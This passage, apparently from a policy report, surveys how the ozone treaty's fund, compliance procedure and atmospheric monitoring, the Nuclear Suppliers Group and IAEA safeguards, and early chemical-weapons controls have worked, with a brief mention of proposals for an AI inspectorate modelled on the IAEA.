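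The $965 million for 2024–26 was a record, as Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) notes. The United States later argued that it was too much. In 2025, American delegates said the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*.

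In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is unspent money from earlier periods. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, called the package adequate. Many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks, so the package covers between 41% and 57% of the estimated need. The large carry-over lets donors argue that recipients cannot spend money that fast, but it does not show that the panel overestimated the cost of meeting the later targets.

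### Paying factories to stop making CFCs

At first the fund mostly paid companies to stop using CFCs. But if refrigerator makers switch while the chemical plants keep running, the surplus lowers the price of CFCs, which gives other buyers more reason to use them. The fund therefore began paying to close the plants as well.

In March 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to give China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010. In November it agreed to give India $82 million on similar terms. Each country accepted a falling limit on annual output and received the money in yearly instalments, after auditors checked that it had kept to the limit. China's limit started at about 45,000 tonnes and India's at about 22,600, so the fund paid roughly $3.30 per kilogram of annual production in China and $3.60 in India. China closed its last declared plants in July 2007 and India stopped in August 2008,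 both ahead of schedule.

Helping users to convert cost more than closing plants. The OECD reports that in 1997 the World Bank was spending about $5 for each kilogram it expected to eliminate, and the United Nations Development Programme nearly $8. A country that closes its plants still has to help its refrigerator makers switch, so the costs of closure and conversion together give an idea of what it cost to remove one kilogram from both supply and demand.

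Russia could not draw on the fund because the treaty classed it as a developed country. In October 1998 the World Bank arranged a separate initiative, under which ten governments pledged about $19 million towards closing Russia's plants. Production ended in December 2000, when Russia had been in breach of the treaty for almost five years.

### Russia's breach and the compliance procedure

In 1990 the parties adopted a procedure for dealing with members that break the rules. Another party or the secretariat can report a suspected breach, and a government can report itself. The report goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which gathers information and looks for what the procedure calls an "amicable solution". The committee can only make recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which can arrange aid, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the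 treaty. Suspension could include the right to trade in the controlled chemicals, which would put the member in much the same position as a state outside the treaty.

The drafters wanted to avoid anything resembling a trial. One participant, quoted by the OECD, said that a government put through a judicial process would become defensive, which would harm the ozone layer. The procedure was also based on the view that most breaches come from technical, administrative or economic problems, a fair description of Russia's situation in the 1990s.

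In May 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the end-of-year deadline for phasing out CFCs and asked for more time. The Implementation Committee treated the announcement as a self-report and asked for data and a plan. The parties took up the committee's recommendations in Vienna in December. They supported international aid for Russia, on condition that it report its progress, and restricted its exports despite its objection.

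The aid came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that helps countries in transition from communism. The facility was willing to tie its grants to the committee's findings, which gave the committee influence it did not have under the treaty. From July 1996, Russia exported the chemicals only to developing countries that were parties to the treaty and to members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It remained in breach of the treaty that year, and the parties expected it to be in breach in 1997 too.

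The export limits mattered because smugglers were selling new CFCs as recycled ones, which the treaty let countries trade freely. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal trade as a whole came to 20,000 tonnes a year. Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva* criticised the committee for refusing to charge Russia with breaking the rules on this trade, a charge that could have led to severe sanctions.

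In 1997 the parties tightened the rules for everyone. A state that keeps making a chemical after its deadline may no longer export used or recycled supplies of it, and every party must license its imports and exports. But the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

Russia's plants eventually closed, which suggests that conditional aid can work on a government that admits the problem and wants help. The case provides less evidence about a government that does not know of a breach or hides one.

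### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow insulating foam. By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making it, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Scientists can check such reports by estimating how much CFC-11 the atmosphere contains and how much of it sunlight destroys each year, then calculating what emissions would account for the change in the total.

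The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and about one part in 52 of it, or 104,000 tonnes, broke down each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. If it later fell by only 37,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 67,000. The breakdown rate is uncertain. At one part in 57, both emissions estimates would be about 9,000 tonnes lower, but the rise of 13,000 between them would hardly change. Scientists can therefore be more confident that emissions rose than of their exact level.

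Montzka and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had grown by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but that leakage should have been declining, so new production was the most likely explanation. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

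Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source of the emissions using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When concentrations jumped, they used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of eastern China's increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The team found no significant increase in the other areas that monitoring stations could observe, so the origin of the rest of the global rise is unknown.

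Chinese officials acknowledged some illegal production but said their inspectors had found far too little to explain the measurements. The government inspected foam makers, prosecuted offenders and expanded its own monitoring. The parties discussed the case at their meetings and asked for more information, but did not formally find China in non-compliance.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) reported a drop of 18,000 tonnes in one year, give or take 6,000, to about 52,000. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) put that region's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 below the 2014–17 average. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but some producers may have stopped before the first study appeared, because emissions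 of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had already declined a year or two earlier.

The episode also shows a limit of the production buy-outs. Auditors could check that declared plants had closed, but they had no list of undeclared ones. The foam made in those years still contains gas that will leak for decades. Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China might hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of this gas than it would have otherwise.

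### What measurements of the air can trace

Remote stations can detect a change in worldwide emissions because the gas lasts long enough to mix through the atmosphere. Tracing that change to a country requires frequent readings downwind of the source, before the air has mixed. Two stations near eastern China happened to be in a position to take such readings. Much of the world has no such stations, and a similar breach there might show up only as an unexplained rise in global emissions.

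Even with good readings, scientists can trace emissions only to a region, not to a factory. The readings also show where the gas escaped, which may not be where it was made. One country could produce CFC-11 and export it to another, where foam makers release it. Scientists have to distinguish new production from leaks out of old products by indirect means, such as a matching rise in carbon tetrachloride. Identifying a plant requires customs records, inspections or informants.

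Countries that might host new stations worry about legal liability and control over their data, and the parties failed to agree on arrangements in November 2026. Four months earlier, the fund's Executive Committee had decided to run pilot monitoring projects, as the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports.

### The Kigali Amendment

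Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year. China, India and Brazil had for years opposed even negotiating HFC limits under the ozone treaty, according to NRDC's *Mixed Signals and Missed Opportunities*. In October 2016, after seven years of talks, the treaty's parties adopted limits in Kigali.

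| Group | Limits begin | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Separate timetables let the most reluctant countries join without delaying the others. China and India, which had bargained alongside each other in 1990, ended up in different groups, with starting dates four years apart.

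The amendment took effect in 2019, after the required 20 parties had ratified. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) gives 2033 as the start of the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties. Even so, by mid-November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified, including the United States, China and India. allAfrica lists Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan as the African states that have not. The future ban may have helped persuade governments that plan ahead, but most governments joined long before it could restrict their trade. They already belonged to a treaty that paid for compliance, and the market for older chemicals was shrinking.

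Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). These results are based largely on what governments report.

### Gaps in present enforcement

For at least one gas, HFC-23, measurements show much more in the air than reported emissions can explain. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and factories are supposed to capture and destroy it. In 2025 the parties invited governments to investigate their own emissions voluntarily. In 2026 they asked scientists for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements, again voluntarily.

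The same factories can also keep making HCFC-22 in large quantities for plastics after they stop selling it as a refrigerant. The treaty does not count chemicals used entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because the manufacturing process is supposed to consume them. But some feedstock escapes during manufacture, and some could go to illegal buyers. Gallagher described the same weakness in 1992, when negotiators already suspected that feedstock plants were venting carbon tetrachloride.

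Smuggling has grown harder to police because there are many more products to recognise. Developing countries reported using eight HCFCs when they were about to freeze them in 2013. In 2023, before the HFC freeze, they reported 58 HFCs and blends, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). The agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, calculates that smuggled HFCs can earn more than €20,000 a tonne in the European Union. A 2022 industry estimate put illegal HFCs at up to 30% of the European market. The firms behind that estimate lose sales to smugglers and have reason to stress the problem, but a 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hesse found that about a quarter of one common refrigerant was illegal.

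Governments would catch more of this trade if they consistently used the licences that parties agreed in 1997 to introduce. In a review of 100 national systems, only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports and only 29 issued one for each shipment. About a quarter covered goods in transit. Each year since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties have failed to report where their imports came from, so officials cannot match their imports with other countries' exports. The treaty requires governments to report that they have a licensing system, but nobody checks whether it works.

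In Kigali in November 2026, the parties considered better licensing, fuller data and measures against illegal trade. They could not agree even on voluntary tools, and postponed the matter until 2027.

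## Nuclear exports and the states that control them

A country that joined the ozone treaty regained full access to trade with its members. By contrast, the main nuclear exporters have refused since the mid-1970s to sell certain equipment to most countries, including many that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and obey it.

The equipment is used for two processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a bomb. Reprocessing dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A country that has reactors but neither process cannot make the explosive material, so the few states able to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants have had unusual influence over who gets nuclear weapons.

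### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provides for help in obtaining it, and the five agree to negotiate towards disarmament. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

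The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states to enter into force. France and China therefore could not delay it, but it took effect without them, and neither joined until 1992. France was becoming a major exporter of nuclear plants in those years and had no treaty obligation to restrict its sales.

### What inspectors measure

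Several proposals for an AI inspectorate take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Its safeguards resemble an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 30 and ships out 25, it should hold 105. If inspectors find 103, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

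The agency judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a state to make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 2 missing kilograms fall well short. But a large reprocessing plant may separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Shorter accounting periods and cameras reduce this problem but do not remove it, which is one reason exporters decided to withhold such plants instead of relying on inspections.

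Enrichment poses a different difficulty, because most of the work is done at low enrichment levels, where the plant has to process the most uranium. By the standard formula, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, enriching uranium to 4.5% for fuel takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%. A country can do nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb under inspection and then finish quickly, so inspectors can give other governments only a short warning.

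For two decades the agency mostly checked what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors see more sites and ask for more information, but signing it is voluntary. When the agency's board finds a breach, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

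### How India used competing suppliers

India built its nuclear programme by getting rival suppliers to compete. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe reconstructs the negotiations in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy commission, made sure each seller knew that others were interested. France agreed in 1951 to study a reactor for India. In 1955 Britain, afraid of losing the market, gave India a better design and more control over it. That July, while the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then kept the Americans uncertain about what the Soviet Union had offered. Each superpower wanted the sale partly because it doubted that the other would do enough to keep India from building a bomb.

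Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on unenriched uranium. They made the deal in 1956, before the IAEA existed, and asked India only to promise peaceful use. An American firm helped design the plant that separated the reactor's plutonium, apparently without needing an export licence.

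In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. The test did not violate the NPT because India had not joined the treaty.

The treaty would not have prevented this from happening again. It requires member states to demand safeguards on what they export and on the material their equipment produces. A buyer outside the treaty could still keep its other plants closed to inspectors. For example, it could buy a safeguarded reactor, train its engineers there and then build another reactor to make plutonium.

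### Seven suppliers meet in London

In April 1975, officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met privately in London, starting what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany had resisted the meeting until Washington and Moscow pressed them. Because the group was informal, it could include France, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

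The members had agreed on common export rules by January 1976 and published them through the IAEA in 1978, when there were fifteen members. Under the rules:

- Buyers had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions.
- Anything on an agreed list had to be under IAEA safeguards.
- Buyers needed the supplier's consent before reselling the most sensitive goods.
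- Suppliers were to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. If they did sell one, safeguards would also cover copies that the buyer built within the next twenty years.

Each government wrote the rules into its own export law, and the group had no penalty for breaking them. The members had not yet agreed to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear plants. Canada and the United States soon required these inspections in their own contracts, but France and West Germany were unwilling to lose customers by doing the same.

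That changed after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In 1992, with both holdouts now in favour, the group agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities as a condition of new sales, except to the five nuclear powers. It also began to control dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The safeguards rule worked much like a ban on trade with non-parties, since a state outside the NPT could buy a reactor only if it accepted the inspections the treaty would have imposed.

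Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined the group in the 1990s and China in 2004. By 2013 it had 48 members.

### Reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan

South Korea began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons after 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that allies would have to do more for their own defence. It asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have a weapon within ten years.

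The United States first tried to persuade South Korea by proposing a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. South Korea welcomed the offer, hoping to use it to get better terms elsewhere. The United States then turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. By January 1976 South Korea was backing down.

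The payment to France went to a producer, whereas the ozone fund mostly paid users to switch. One determined seller could have undone the arrangement, so its consent was worth buying. The case is weaker evidence for the effect of the suppliers' group itself, because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence as well as for reactors, and most of the pressure came before the members had settled their guidelines.

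Pakistan had another route to the bomb when its supplier withdrew. France signed a contract in 1976 to build it a reprocessing plant, and the Ford administration objected that August. France pulled out in 1978, after handing over much of the design. Pakistan was already working on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from a Dutch firm in the mid-1970s. The suppliers had blocked the plutonium route for the time being, but Pakistan made its first bombs with uranium.

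### West Germany, Brazil and Romania

In June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American firms had wanted the reactor contract but could not offer enrichment or reprocessing technology. Under pressure from the United States, West Germany agreed to strict safeguards and announced in 1977 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but it refused to cancel the deal.

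Brazil got little from the programme. Debt and rising costs stopped most of the construction, the German enrichment method never worked on an industrial scale, and the reprocessing plant was not built. Only one of the eight reactors has been completed, and it took about 25 years. Meanwhile, the Brazilian navy secretly developed its own centrifuges, which the government revealed in 1987.

Romania, a party to the NPT, bought sensitive equipment even after the guidelines. Canada had courted it so eagerly in the 1960s that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In the mid-1970s Romania negotiated with American and French firms for hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. It bought them in 1978 from a company in France, a founding member of the suppliers' group, at a better price and with less intrusive inspections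 than the Americans offered. By 1985 Romanian scientists had used them to extract a small amount of plutonium.

### Gheorghe's case for collusion

Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers spreads nuclear weapons and that collusion prevents that spread. Competing suppliers cut prices, add sensitive equipment and relax their conditions to win contracts. To illustrate the buyer's advantage, she calculates that a country that can approach ten suppliers and play four off against each other at a time has 210 possible combinations, compared with only 5 if there are five suppliers. If all the suppliers follow the same rules, the country has nothing to gain by switching between them.

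Sellers do not collude on their own, because each wants market share. Gheorghe thinks that only great powers can make them collude, and that how well this works depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. She checked this against the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
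|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, as Gheorghe's theory predicts. According to her *Market of Doom*, more than thirty states have sought the bomb and only ten have obtained it.

The pattern fits, but three periods are too few to separate the effect of the suppliers' group from everything else that changed. The NPT was gaining members, and orders for new reactors collapsed in many countries after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so suppliers had fewer contracts to compete over. Gheorghe also sets aside why states want the bomb. Great powers can coerce a few determined buyers partly because most countries keep their treaty promise without being pushed, and a supplier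 agreement cannot explain why they do.

The early 1980s fit poorly with the part of her theory about rivalry. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the two superpowers were rearming, yet they kept cooperating over nuclear exports. Either the rivalry was milder than it looked or a strong shared interest can survive it. This bears on her forecast that China, Russia and the United States will be unable to keep the suppliers cooperating and that proliferation will increase sharply. Her better evidence for that forecast is China's sale of reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept inspections of all its plants.

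### Sellers outside the group

The Khan network sold nuclear technology that members of the suppliers' group refused to sell. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates supplied centrifuge parts and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya plans for a bomb. They ordered components from workshops and traders in several countries, including some whose governments belonged to the group. In October 2003, authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

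Pakistani officials described the network as a rogue operation. Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government had an interest in exporting centrifuges. She treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that show the group's strength, since they had to turn to a supplier outside it. But only a few states want nuclear weapons, so an embargo has to stop those few, and one outside supplier served three of them.

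North Korea built its first bomb without the network. It joined the NPT in 1985 and built its own reactor at Yongbyon, using a British design that had been public for years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples did not match the plutonium it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal, and in 1994 agreed to freeze the Yongbyon plants in exchange for an American offer of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a plutonium device in 2006.

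A state may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government can therefore acquire technology as a member and leave when ready to use it. In the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, edited by Harris (2016), the physicist Robert Rosner calls sanctions on North Korea a failure of enforcement, but he also finds it remarkable that the treaty has seen so few major violations.

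Rosner also describes a more gradual problem, in which high-precision manufacturing equipment that was once rare becomes ordinary and governments can no longer control who has it. A centrifuge plant needs much less space and electricity than the plants that enriched uranium in the 1940s, so it is easier to hide. Export controls make such a plant slower and more expensive to build, but they do little once a country can make the machines itself.

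### The 2008 exemption for India

The United States refused nuclear trade with India for three decades because India had tested a nuclear device, but later reversed this policy. President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and American, French and Russian firms wanted to sell it reactors. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand withheld their agreement until the last days of negotiations.

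India agreed to open 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors to inspection, keep them separate from its military plants and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters counted this as a gain because inspectors would see more than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons.

India's exemption also weakened the incentive behind the 1992 rule. India could now trade with the group's members and keep its nuclear weapons, although other countries had given up such weapons and accepted full inspections to get the same trade. China later supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. When a key producing state wants an exception badly enough, the other members can do little to prevent it.

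### Fuel and aid in return for restraint

Peaceful nuclear aid is a side payment, in the sense used for the ozone cases. The United States began offering it under the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, in exchange for promises not to build weapons, and the NPT made the offer general. Because the aid consists of nuclear technology, it also makes weapons easier to build, as CIRUS showed.

Fuel guarantees are meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants by ensuring that they can always buy reactor fuel. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes the used fuel back, so Iran gets the electricity but does not keep the plutonium in the used fuel. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large reactor. Governments and a private foundation had pledged about $150 million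 to it. A member state can buy from the bank if political disputes cut off its normal supplies, provided it is complying with its safeguards agreement.

No country has yet drawn on the fuel bank. The commercial market already supplies fuel reliably to nearly everyone, so the bank's guarantee adds little. The guarantee also does not require buyers to give up enrichment. Buyers remember, too, that the United States promised fuel for India's Tarapur power station but stopped supplying it after American law changed in 1978. France took over the supply four years later.

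Some suppliers ask for more in return. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with Washington that American officials came to call the "gold standard". According to Gheorghe, the UAE announced that it no longer felt bound by the pledge after the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran continue enriching. Saudi Arabia has refused to make the same promise and can turn to China, which may ask for less. A fuel guarantee can remove the commercial argument for enrichment, but it does not address a government's worry about its neighbour's bomb.

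### Iran since the war of 2026

Iran built its enrichment programme from centrifuges based on Pakistani designs and then learned to produce its own. It limited enrichment under the 2015 deal in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were among the places hit in the second war.

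Before the 2025 strikes, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the IAEA's warning that Iran could make up to ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the estimate dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size or location. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

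In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would follow, but Iran's foreign ministry had just denied that any were planned at the bombed sites (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*).

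Inspections of the bombed sites had not resumed by November. Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, just before the 2025 war, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

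Iranian politicians are openly discussing withdrawal from the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) connects this debate to the American aim of stopping any Iranian nuclear programme. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of parliament's national security committee, said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026), a Russian report citing an Iranian news agency.

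Export controls failed to stop Iran from building its nuclear facilities. Bombing destroyed them, but it also ended the inspections that showed what Iran had. Iranian engineers still know how to build centrifuges. The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but other governments are now much less able to judge for how long.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the NPT every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In New York on 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had prepared four drafts, the last of which still had brackets, marking disputed text, around a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", as NPT News in Review's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026) records.

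The United States insisted on mentioning Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), which also faults the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. Do then proposed a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews. Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

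In Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Do calls a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty remains in force, though, and the suppliers' export rules do not depend on its conferences. The failure does show how far Russia and the United States have moved from their cooperation in the 1970s, when they pressed their allies to join the London meetings.

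### Is the suppliers' group an unfair cartel?

India regarded IAEA safeguards from the start as a way for the haves to keep the have-nots down. The complaint has some force, because five states keep their nuclear weapons under a treaty that forbids them to everyone else. Exporters also wrote the rules of the suppliers' group without giving buyers a vote. Producers in Russia, China and western Europe sell nearly all the world's enriched uranium, and they profit when other countries do not make their own.

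It is an unusual cartel, however. Its members still compete to sell reactors, and France expected compensation for giving up its South Korean contract. Despite the refusal, South Korea developed its nuclear technology, joined the suppliers' group in 1995 and now exports reactors. Countries that do not want the bomb also benefit when their neighbours cannot easily build one.

These points answer the charge of commercial greed better than the charge of inequality, and resentment of that inequality has practical consequences. Brazil, for instance, has declined to sign the Additional Protocol, citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. The ozone fund dealt with a similar grievance by giving recipients half the seats on the committee that spends the money. The suppliers' group has instead admitted some of its critics, including Brazil and Argentina, which could have sold sensitive technology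 themselves. Each admission brings a potential competitor under the rules, but it also gives another state a veto because the group works by consensus. India has sought admission for more than a decade, and Gheorghe reports that China, which would rather admit Pakistan, has kept it out.

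## Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

Nuclear exporters could withhold a few specialised plants from nearly everyone, but ordinary factories can make chemical weapons from ingredients that other industries need. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent (US Senate Republican Policy Committee, *Important Questions Remain*, 1997). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore depended on the United States and Russia, which held nearly all the declared weapons, and on the private companies that made the ingredients.

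### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep them. Iraq was a party to it, yet used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops in the 1980s. In 1984, UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people.

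Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies and dealers. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold it more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and a Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. When one government restricted a chemical, Iraqi buyers could look for it in another country. Australia proposed that the exporting states coordinate their controls, and in 1985 they began meeting as the Australia Group.

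Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is informal and works by consensus. Its members agree on a list of chemicals and equipment that need an export licence, then refuse licences to buyers they suspect of making weapons. The controls came too late to disarm Iraq, which was learning to make some ingredients itself and went on using gas until its war with Iran ended in 1988. They also did not reduce the much larger stocks in the United States and the Soviet Union.

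### The agreement between the two main holders

In 1989, in Wyoming, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and inspect each other's sites. In June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a further agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Each side could keep 5,000 tons, less than a fifth of what either held.

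Neither country ratified the 1990 agreement. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), it still served its purpose of advancing the talks on a worldwide ban. The Convention adopted many of its provisions, but not the right to keep 5,000 tons. The United States had also wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Bush gave up that demand in 1991, and negotiators finished the text the following year.

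The Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy the ones they have. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified. Unlike the ozone treaty, it did not require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the controlled goods, so neither of the two main holders, the United States and Russia, could stop it from starting. Neither had ratified when Hungary became the 65th state to do so on 31 October 1996, which fixed the starting date at 29 April 1997.

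### What companies asked for in the inspections

The treaty required inspections of private factories, and inspectors checking for nerve agents might also learn how a company makes its products. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the larger American producers, worked with the government on this problem for about twenty years. Two weeks before the treaty took effect, the association's president, Frederick Webber, told senators that companies had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's opponents (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The companies helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, then tested them in real plants.

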